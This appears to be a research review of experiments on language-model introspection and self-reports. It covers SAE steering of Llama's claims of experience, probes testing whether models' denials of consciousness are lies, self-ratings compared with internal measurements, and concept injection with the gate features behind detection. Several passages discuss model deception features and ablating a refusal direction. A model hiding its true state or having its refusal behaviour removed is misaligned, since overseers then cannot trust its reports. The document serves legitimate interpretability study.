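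### A general shift towards "yes"

Steering might simply make Llama more likely to say yes, a bias that also complicates experiments that inject concepts into a model's activations. Berg and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they repeated the steering after each of the three control prompts, with 20 trials per setting, Llama never claimed to have experiences.

The controls rule out a uniform shift toward yes unless Llama was almost certain to deny experience before the steering. Going from 30% to 96% raises the odds of a yes from 3:7 to 24:1, a factor of 56. Suppose suppression multiplies the odds by 56 in every context. If Llama would normally answer yes to a control prompt once in 10,000 times, suppression would raise the rate to about 0.6%, and 60 trials would most likely contain no yes. If it would normally answer yes once in 1,000 times, the steered rate would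 be about 5%, and the chance of seeing no yes in 60 trials would be only 4%.

A more direct check would be to keep the self-referential prompt and the steering but ask unrelated questions, such as whether Llama is in Paris. Berg and colleagues do not report asking any. They also do not report steering with random or unrelated features, so we do not know whether the effect is specific to deception and roleplay features.

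Other studies show why such controls are useful. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), suppressing deception in Llama 3.1 70B turned fabricated answers into honest ones far more often than random steering did, although the estimates are imprecise. Deception steering can therefore have a larger effect than a random control. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) shows that steering can change self-reports indirectly. Removing twelve "shortcut" response directions from the model's activations nearly eliminated the effect of steering on its self-reports, while removing random directions left 99% of the effect. At least in that case, the steering seems to have worked largely through general habits of responding.

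Berg and colleagues did test one alternative explanation in some detail. Training with human feedback (RLHF) often teaches assistants to deny being conscious, so suppressing the features might just weaken the effects of that training. If so, suppression should also produce more of the other content that RLHF discourages. The researchers scored Llama's output from 1 to 5 in five areas, with 20 trials each. Under suppression, violent, toxic and self-harm content all scored 1.00, the lowest possible.

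They conclude that steering had no systematic effect, but amplification raised the score for toxic content from 1.00 to 2.05 and for political bias from 1.35 to 1.90. This helps their case, because toxicity should not have gone up if amplification strengthened Llama's compliance with its training. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) offers weaker support. It describes an introspection direction that is nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests (cosine similarity 0.063). But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the introspection direction is not one of the deception features.

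### Whether the denials are lies

A different approach is to look in a model's activations for signs that it is lying when it denies being conscious. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) did this for models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the true answer to a yes-or-no question is yes.

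Such a classifier could learn to predict the model's answer instead of the truth. To prevent this, they included questions the model has a reason to answer falsely, such as whether it knows how to make illicit drugs. They also included runs in which they told the model to always say yes or always say no. The method seems to work reasonably well. When they made Qwen3-32B answer yes to questions about its own sentience, the probability of a yes was close to 1, while the classifier's estimate stayed below 0.35.

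Kaiser and Enderby then used 51 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" Llama 3.1 70B gave an average probability of 0.23 to yes, and the classifier gave 0.21. For the same questions about humans, the figures were 0.96 and 0.98. The classifier's results therefore show no sign that the denials are lies. Kaiser and Enderby note that a model can be truthful in this sense and still be wrong about itself. Training a model to deny consciousness might also change what it represents as true, which the classifier could not detect.

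This result may not hold in Berg and colleagues' setting, because Kaiser and Enderby asked their questions without a self-referential prompt. They think a model may need such a prompt to enter a state it would report as experience, and they plan to repeat the test with one.

Kaiser and Enderby also did not steer any SAE features, so Berg and colleagues' central result could still hold. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the features may track compliance with post-training, and that suppressing them puts the model into a different belief state instead of exposing a hidden one. Amplifying the features increased toxic content, which fits poorly with the idea that they track compliance. The claim about belief states does not depend on that idea, and running the classifier during steering would test it. If suppression reveals an existing belief, the classifier should detect that belief before steering,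 at least once the self-referential prompt is in place.

### Features that respond to cue words

A feature's label can be wrong even when the feature separates two kinds of text very well. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset across six models. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text.

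They first inserted a few words into the ordinary text, using the words that activated each feature most. Adding "wait" or "let" does not turn a description of a kitchen into reasoning, so a reasoning feature should not respond. They measured the response as Cohen's d:

d = (average activation with the words − average activation without them) / standard deviation.

In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the features responded with a d of at least 0.2. This threshold includes small effects, but many were large. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 66 of the 100 features had a d of 0.8 or more.

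Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted words. A language model guessed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. Some contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine written as if someone were thinking aloud. Others paraphrased real reasoning and were meant to leave the feature inactive. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

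The zero is partly due to how strict the test is. A search that continues until it finds failures will probably find some for most features, including useful ones. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their test of single features would miss. The results from inserting words are harder to dismiss, because they show that a few words are often enough.

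Ma and colleagues explain the pattern by the sparsity penalty. Suppose that activations during reasoning contain a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction. Suppose they also contain variation of total size 1 spread over 100 other directions, or about 0.1 on each, because people can word the same reasoning in many ways. If all the directions are perpendicular and λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty reduces every strength by 0.2 and sets anything below 0.2 to zero. The cue, which only accompanies the reasoning, survives at 0.8, while the SAE loses about 95% of the other directions, which carry the reasoning itself.

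Deception is at least as varied as reasoning, and texts about it share obvious cues such as "secretly", "pretended" and "cover story". A feature that responds to those words would be labelled "deception" but might never fire on a plainly worded lie. Berg and colleagues did not test their features on such lies, or on honest text containing the cue words.

### Coffee, coffins and steering strength

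In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's early SAE results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The basic method worked. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

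Other labels were wrong in ways that only further testing revealed. A feature labelled "references to coffee" in a later layer fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket". A feature labelled as discussions of climate change fired on more than 96% of all tokens. Another, supposedly about wine and coffee, did not fire on the word "coffee" alone but fired on "cup of poison".

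Features with similar labels could also behave differently. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and had different effects under steering. Ronge and colleagues also found five coffee features in a single layer and chose ten terms to fit each feature's label. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more strongly than the other four.

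The effects of steering also depended on its strength. Steering with a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and the grammar had begun to break down by 8. Steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

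These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how many SAE labels are wrong. Ronge and colleagues also fixed the random seed, and a single completion that changes from baseball to soccer could be chance. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, ran ten seeds at each of 13 strengths, and all six features had effects in the same direction, so one lucky setting or one bad label can't explain their result. But six features with similar labels could share a cue, or a side effect on yes-or-no answers.

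*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that when steering takes Llama 3.3 70B off topic, the model sometimes interrupts its answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the task while the steering continues. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely do this. A brief answer such as "Yes. I am." leaves little room for such a correction, so steering might have a weaker effect on longer answers.

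Berg and colleagues do not report how active the six features are when the unsteered Llama denies being conscious. If the denial is deceptive and the features are labelled correctly, they should be more active than when Llama truthfully denies having a driving licence. If they are equally inactive in both cases, suppressing them is not removing a deception that was already under way.

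## Self-ratings compared with internal measurements

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured the internal states of unsteered models in ordinary conversations and compared the measurements with the models' ratings of their own state from 0 to 9. The ratings were very weakly related to the models' state before they were asked for a rating. They followed the state after the question more closely, but the question itself had shifted that state.

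According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), Anthropic already uses numeric self-ratings and interviews in its system cards to assess the possible welfare of its models, but warns that they may mainly reflect training.

### Four probes and one digit

Martorell and Bianchi studied three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had a ten-turn conversation with a simulated user on each of 100 topics, 40 of which were meant to bring out a particular state.

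The researchers built probes for wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). For the wellbeing probe, each model answered 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once when told to be sad and once when told to be happy. The probe is the direction from the average sad activations to the average happy ones, adjusted so that a few very large coordinates do not dominate it.

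To check the probes, the researchers steered pairs of replies towards opposite ends of each probe's scale and asked another language model which reply sounded happier, more interested and so on. It chose correctly 63 to 97% of the time, depending on the steered model and the state. So the probes capture something about how a reply sounds, though part of this may be writing style. The instruction for boredom, for example, was to keep responses minimal.

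For the rating, the researchers asked for a single digit and averaged the ten possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it:

r = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9).

After the first turn of a conversation about a minimalist move, Llama 3.1 8B's wellbeing rating was 5.29. The rating is an average of the possible digits, weighted by probability, so it can change slightly even when the most likely digit stays the same for many turns.

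### Readings before and after the question

Asking people to report an emotion can change their physical response to it. If the same is true of language models, a rating could accurately report a state that the question itself produced. An internal measurement taken only after the question would then agree with the rating, making the rating look like a good measure of the model's state during the earlier conversation.

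Martorell and Bianchi therefore took one reading before the question, averaged over the model's latest reply. They then asked the question in a separate copy of the conversation, so it could not influence later turns, and took a second reading at the token where the model begins its answer. For comparison, they took a third reading in the original conversation, at the token where the model begins its next reply to the user.

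The table gives averages over the eight models. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe reading rises by one standard deviation, after allowing for the usual change from turn to turn.

| State | Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 | Change in probe reading, turn 1 to 10 | Association before the question | Association after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
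| Wellbeing | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Over a conversation, the average model rated itself happier, more interested and more focused, but the probe readings for those states fell. The ratings alone would therefore give the wrong trend for three of the four states.

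Eight models and four states give 32 combinations. The probe's reading before the question had a significant positive association with the self-rating in 13 of them, and in those it explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the rating within a conversation. The reading after the question had a significant positive association in 19, and in those it explained an average of 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they include only the significant combinations. Over all 32, the averages are 1.0% and 8.4%.

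Readings at the first token of the earlier reply were almost as weakly associated with the ratings as averages over the whole reply were, so the difference does not come from comparing an average with a single token. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last response, instead of how it felt now, did not help much, and the association with the earlier reading was still at most 0.11.

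An earlier version of the paper reached a much more favourable conclusion. Across 40 conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, the ratings correlated with the readings before the question at 0.40 to 0.76. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, where the current version gives associations of 0.07 and 0.11. These are different statistics, and the current version also uses more conversations and calculates the probes differently. It also adjusts for change over turns, but that can't fully explain the difference, because without the adjustment 11 of the 32 associations are significantly negative and only 7 are significantly positive. A strong correlation between a probe and a rating in one model and one set of conversations is therefore weak evidence until someone replicates it.

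### What the question changes

The question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the start of an ordinary reply. On average, the readings shifted toward sadness, boredom, distraction and impulsiveness.

Questions unrelated to feelings had nearly the same effect. Martorell and Bianchi also asked for ratings of length, formality and the user's state. For each of the six kinds of question they tried, the median shift was between 2.8 and 3.1 standard deviations, and the average direction was the same.

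This suggests that the shifts may come from the answer format rather than a change of mood. Every question required a single digit, and a model about to write one digit may resemble a model told to be bored and keep its responses minimal. The largest average shift was towards boredom, at 5.3 standard deviations. Planning also takes many words, so a very short answer might look impulsive. Asking for the same rating within a full paragraph would test whether the format is responsible.

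The question also makes readings from different conversations more alike. In the median combination, readings after the question varied only a fifth as much as those at the start of an ordinary reply. Readings at the first tokens of successive ordinary replies were moderately correlated, at 0.41 to 0.58, but the correlation between the reading after the question and the one at the start of the next ordinary reply was only 0.00 to 0.17.

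Some trace of the conversation remains after the question. The correlation between self-ratings and internal measurements taken after the question rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 over the last four turns. If the question erased everything before it, the correlation should not change with the length of the conversation.

### Drawing on a direction without measuring the earlier state

Steering shows that the ratings depend on these directions. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the whole conversation, including the question and the answer, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations and the opposite way in two. The average difference between steering down and steering up was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for each of the other states.

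They then steered different parts of the text in Llama 3.2 3B, keeping the words the same.

| State | Steering everything | Steering only before the question | Steering from the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

The figures are changes in rating points. Steering before the question barely changed three of the four ratings, even though it moved the readings taken over the model's last reply by 9 to 16 times their usual standard deviation.

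Suppose two conversations have wellbeing readings of +1 and −1. The self-rating question shifts both to around −3 and shrinks the gap between them, so they might now be at −2.9 and −3.1, or the other way round. The model then answers with a digit that depends partly on the new reading, since adding to the wellbeing direction at this point raises the digit. But the digit is almost no help in telling which conversation was at +1 before the question.

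This experiment resembles the test with the insult and the tax forms, but uses steering instead of the insult. Attention could have retrieved the altered activations from the earlier tokens, but for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity it evidently retrieved very little that affected the rating. Focus is a partial exception. The experiment would be worth repeating in the larger models.

The timing of a question also matters in experiments with stronger emotions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models mentioned pain in only 5 of 1,800 self-reports when their earlier text had been written under a pain vector. When the researchers kept their emotion vectors on during the question and the answer, the reports showed some trace of sadness and fear.

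The steering effects are not always specific to the probe. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi compared each probe with 20 random directions of the same size. In the 3B model, the interest, focus and impulsivity probes each had a larger effect than all 20, but seven random directions changed the wellbeing rating more than its probe did. In the 1B model, only the wellbeing probe had a larger effect than all the random directions.

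The association after the question also has a simpler possible explanation than the model reporting a state. The researchers took the reading at the token where the model computes the digit, so the probe could be detecting the answer as it forms. The readings after the questions about length and formality barely predicted the wellbeing rating, but that result fits this explanation and a state specific to the wellbeing question equally well.

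### One rating, four probes

If a wellbeing rating measures wellbeing, the wellbeing probe should predict it better than the other three probes. The matching probe was the best predictor of a rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and random matching would give about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

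A more sensitive test found that the ratings tracked the matching probe slightly better than the others (p = 0.013), so they are somewhat specific. But the ratings also seem to share a component that the probe readings lack. Ratings of wellbeing and focus had a correlation of 0.42, while the probe readings for the same two states had correlations of −0.05 before the questions and 0.16 after them. This would happen if the model tended to give higher ratings overall in some conversations.

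The ratings do not clearly separate the model from the user either. A model's rating of its own wellbeing had an association of 0.39 with its rating of "the assistant" in the third person and 0.27 with its rating of the user. For focus, the association was stronger with its rating of the user. This fits the finding that Claude's emotion vectors do not distinguish the Assistant's emotions from anyone else's.

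Self-ratings from larger models did not match the earlier state noticeably better. Each doubling of model size raised or lowered the association between self-ratings and the state measured before the question by at most 0.04 for any state. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* cites work by Mazeika and colleagues in which self-reported feelings and choices agree more in more capable models. The two results could both be right, because a model's answers can become more consistent with each other without matching its activations any better.

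Even if self-ratings are strongly associated with internal measurements taken before the question, the model could be inferring its rating from the conversation, as an outsider could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in experiments where a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or outperformed Llama 3.1 8B. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

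Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of compute or less. To apply this test to a wellbeing rating, one could give the same transcript to a different model of similar size and see whether it predicts the first model's probe reading as well as the first model's own rating does. Experiments that add a known concept to a model's activations, as in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, keep another model from inferring the answer from the text, because the text does not contain it.

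### "Loop", "mirror" and the size of activations

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, published in February 2026, Zachary Dadfar had models write at length about their own processing, which leaves more room for description than a single digit. He then compared the models' word choices with simple statistics of their activations.

Dadfar prompted Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?" He invited the model to invent words for what it found and allowed it to report nothing. He ran the prompt 50 times and counted families of words in each run. The "loop" family includes "recursive", "circular" and "iteration".

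He measured the norm (overall size) of the activation at one early layer for every token. The autocorrelation of these norms is their correlation with the norms one token earlier, so it is high when neighbouring tokens have similar norms. Runs with more "loop" words tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44). In 25 ordinary descriptions of things like roller coasters and knitting, this correlation was only 0.05, although the descriptions had about nine times as many "loop" words.

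The pattern was different in Qwen 2.5 32B, where runs with more words like "mirror" and "reflection" had stronger slow oscillations in activation size (r = 0.62). This correlation was also absent in descriptions of lakes and polished metal (r = −0.09).

| Model | Words | Activation statistic | r in self-examination | r in description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | loop | autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
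| Llama 3.1 70B | surge | peak size | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | mirror | slow oscillation | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | expand | slow oscillation | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | resonance | peak size | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The descriptions serve as a control. In them, "surge" correlates with large activations in Llama whatever the subject, so that correlation is not evidence of self-monitoring.

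The samples are too small to establish that self-examination and description differ for "loop". With only 25 descriptions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.44, and a standard test of the difference between 0.44 and 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.10. For "mirror", the same test gives p ≈ 0.002, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

Dadfar describes five word families and six activation statistics for Llama, which makes 30 possible pairings. A strict correction for 30 tests would require p to be below 0.0017, so "loop", with a p of 0.002, would not pass. He corrected for nine tests, saying that he had chosen the pairings in advance from the meanings of the words, but he had not registered them publicly. The Qwen correlations would pass the stricter correction.

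The choice of pairings affects how much Qwen adds to the Llama result. "Loop" and autocorrelation both involve repetition, but it is harder to see why "mirror" should go with slow oscillation. If any pairing of a word and a statistic in a second model counts as a replication, finding some match is not very surprising. A real test would fix the pairing of "mirror" and slow oscillation beforehand and check for it in a third model.

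Text length may also account for some correlations, because longer runs contain more of almost every word. Dadfar tested ten common words against five statistics, and 16 of the 50 correlations were nominally significant, when chance would produce two or three. Most involved slow oscillation, and these became very small in Qwen once he divided by the length of the text, while the correlation for "mirror" was still 0.60. For autocorrelation in Llama, the correlation for "pull" was 0.40, almost as high as for "loop". Since "pull" is the prompt's name for each step, the statistic may partly reflect how a run is laid out.

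All these correlations compare whole runs. A run could have its steadiest activations in the first half and all its "loop" words in the second, and still support the correlation. Dadfar suggests looking within runs to see whether autocorrelation is higher where the word appears. Even if it is, the text could explain the match. A model that has begun to repeat itself may write "loop" because its context contains its own repetitive output, and the repetition would also make its activations more regular.

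He also steered Llama along a direction that separates self-examination from description. Across 70 pairs of runs, larger increases in "shimmer" words went with larger increases in the variability of activation size (r = 0.36). Steering could have changed each separately, so this correlation does not show that the model was describing the variability. The Qwen experiments involved no steering, so their results are purely correlational.

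Telling Llama that it was only statistical pattern-matching reduced its use of introspective words about twice as much as steering increased it (standardised effects of 1.17 and 0.59). How a model describes its processing therefore depends heavily on what the prompt says about it.

### Using these designs with SAE features

Neither study used SAE features. The *Don't Ask* probes are directions fitted to four chosen states, and activation size is a single number that doesn't show which concepts are active. An SAE could show which other features change when a model rates its wellbeing, such as one for short answers or for customer-satisfaction surveys.

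The timing of the readings is the most useful part of Martorell and Bianchi's method to copy. A feature that fires while the model answers a question about its feelings might be responding to the question. The researcher should therefore read the feature in the conversation before the question is added, at the answer, and at the start of an ordinary reply, and should also ask an unrelated question in the same format for comparison. Steering the feature only before the question would show whether the earlier activity affects the report. Because an SAE sets weak signals to zero, it would also make sense to project the activations onto the feature's decoder direction.

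Dadfar's comparison of self-examination with ordinary description is just as easy to adopt. If a feature correlates with the word "loop" when a model examines itself, researchers should test whether it also does so in texts about roller coasters, using enough texts to detect a difference. They should also test whether the feature correlates with other words that become more common in longer texts.

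An SAE makes the problem of many pairings much worse. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) searches a dictionary of 16,384 features using eight emotional and eight neutral texts, and finds 310 that respond only to the emotional ones. This is a quick way to collect candidates, but it selects features that respond to emotional text, not features that track a state of the model. If a researcher tested all 16,384 features against a wellbeing rating at the usual 5% level, about 800 would pass by chance alone, so the researcher should choose the features on one set of conversations and test them on another.

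## Injected concepts and the mechanism that reports them

A model's self-rating is hard to check when nobody knows for certain what state the model was in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created a known state by adding the direction for a concept to the activations of several Claude models, then asked them whether they noticed anything. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, and they detected the addition and named the concept in about one trial in five.

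### Adding a concept and asking about it

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. The test used vectors for 50 words. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the reply.

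Another language model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the concept, and report the thought before using the word. Without that last condition, a model could succeed by writing "bread" for no apparent reason, noticing the odd word, and inferring the injection from it.

The 20% success rate is for the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported a thought, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while strong ones dominated the reply. With "vegetables", one reply was that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

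Even in a successful trial, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injected concept and named it correctly. Some replies also described the thought as intrusive or emotional, but Lindsey warns that the model may have made up these details. The explanation in the prompt also mattered a good deal. Without it, when Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

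### Four conditions for a genuine report

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true of the model's state.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** This dependence runs through the model's activations, not through text it has already written and can read.
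- **Metacognitive representation.** Before or while it reports, the model represents the fact that it has a thought about bread, and does not merely have bread "in mind".

Concept injection tests accuracy, grounding and internality fairly directly, but metacognitive representation is harder to test. If steering towards "love" makes a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the report is accurate and grounded, but the model may not have recognised the concept before it wrote the word. Answering whether there is an injected thought should require an extra step, because being more likely to say "love" is not enough to answer the question. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

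The model might also claim to detect something only because doing so lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that let Opus 4.1 discuss any concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional, although the text was the same. Its later answer therefore depended on its earlier activations. By contrast, when Martorell and Bianchi steered only the conversation before the question, most self-ratings barely depended on the steering.

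### Controls for a bias towards "yes"

To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The model did not answer yes more often.

Smaller models can fail this control completely. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought. Under the same injections, they also asked it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection raised the model's preference for "Yes" by almost exactly the same amount for both kinds of question (r = 0.999), leaving no additional effect that could count as detection.

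To rule out a general bias as the explanation, they then replaced the yes-or-no question with a test in which they injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters chose correctly about 65% and 88% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. The ability is limited to a narrow range of settings, though. With ten sentences and an average over many layers and strengths, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 16.8%, against 10% for guessing.

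Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions closer to the original question. They studied two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found little general bias towards yes. But when asked whether *another* model had received an injection, the models said yes at many layers as often as when asked about themselves. At one setting, Qwen said yes in 29% of coherent trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where the question about another model drew few yes answers, none of the control questions reached the yes rate of the original question. The models therefore do seem to detect some injections, but a raw detection rate overstates how often.

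### Noticing something without knowing what

The same two models were much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. At its best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of coherent trials, but it named the concept correctly in no more than 14% at any layer. Its wrong guesses depended little on the injected concept. Of 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

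Lederman and Mahowald call this detection content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct names to the steering itself, which makes the model more likely to say the word. Three further results support this explanation.

- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it almost as often, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
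- When they made the concept word appear in the model's earlier reply, correct naming improved more than detection did.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply. With injection at layer 35, correct ones took about 43 words, as if steering needed time to displace "apple".

"Content-agnostic" describes what the model can report, but some concepts are still easier to detect than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Gemma 3 27B, some concepts trigger detection nearly every time and others never do.

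### Evidence carriers and gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how an injection leads a model to answer "yes". They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62 and used the transcoders from Gemma Scope 2 to break the later MLPs into features. At this setting the model detected nearly 40% of injections and gave no false alarms.

Macar and colleagues began with features that favour the answer "No". They multiplied each feature's activation by how far its decoder direction raises "Yes" relative to "No", and kept the 200 features with the most negative scores. Many of these fire on text just before or within negative answers. They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger, whatever its direction. Macar and colleagues call them gates because they maintain the model's default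 denial.

A single transcoder feature can't compute this pattern from the injection, because along any one direction it can only rise or only fall. Several features together can. Let s be the strength of an injection, negative if it points the opposite way, and write

e₁ = ReLU(s), e₂ = ReLU(−s), gate = ReLU(2 − e₁ − e₂).

The gate is at 2 with no injection, at 1 when s is 1 or −1, and at 0 when s is 2 or −2. The evidence carriers are the features that correspond to e₁ and e₂. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of candidates, each sensitive to its own kind of disturbance. Some are related to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and abrupt transitions.

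Macar and colleagues tested the gates by changing them directly.

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a concept, but reset the gates to their values without an injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Inject nothing, but set the gates to their values under an injection | 0% | up to 25.1% |

Silencing the gates was thus enough to make the model sometimes report a thought that was not there. The 200 features that most favour "Yes" had no such effect, so the model seems to report an injection because something has switched off its "No" rather than pushed it towards "Yes".

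The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate during an injection, which shows that they suppress it. But removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. Macar and colleagues take this to mean that many features each contribute a little.

The circuit may explain why models often detect an injected concept but wrongly name it "apple". Different concepts excite different carriers, but these carriers silence the same gates, so a silenced gate holds little information about which concept was injected. Naming the concept depends on later, largely separate parts of the model. When the researchers forced Gemma to begin its reply by claiming a detection, resetting the gates lowered the rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

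The default "No" comes largely from post-training. Gemma's base model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published every training stage, could tell the two cases apart only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Post-training also makes the model deny injections too often. Removing the direction that controls refusals from Gemma raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a small trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

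This study comes closest to explaining a self-report at the level of features. It covers only reports that something was added, in one model, using one set of transcoders. It also does not settle the fourth condition, because a gate that almost any disturbance can turn off need not represent a thought *as* a thought.

### Injected pain

A direction for pain is a more serious test than one for "bread". In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted one from each of 25 open models in five families. They define pain broadly, to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The direction is the average activation on sentences about pain minus the average on control sentences about fear, anger, disgust, things going badly, painless bodily sensations, and neutral facts.

 

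Tagliabue and colleagues first looked for pain among labelled SAE features in three models. Features labelled "pain and suffering" often encoded something else, so the researchers used the averaged direction instead.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Emilio Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they worked on neutral tasks. Ferrara then asked each model to choose what had changed: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. For comparison, each model also answered from the same transcript without the added direction, so the only evidence of the state was its own altered words.

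Qwen2.5 32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Among the smaller models, the highest rate in any condition was 4 of 120, and the transcript alone produced 3 of 120. Keeping the vector on during the question and answer, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, raised the rate to 1.9% at most. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the steering was affecting its answers in general.

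The state was still available to report, since a probe at the last token before the answer distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy, compared with 58 to 77% from the altered words alone. After Ferrara trained small adapters (sets of added weights), the models named the state in every held-out task. But this ability did not generalize to new directions. Models with adapters trained on six directions named new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials under the wording used in training, and often called sadness pain.

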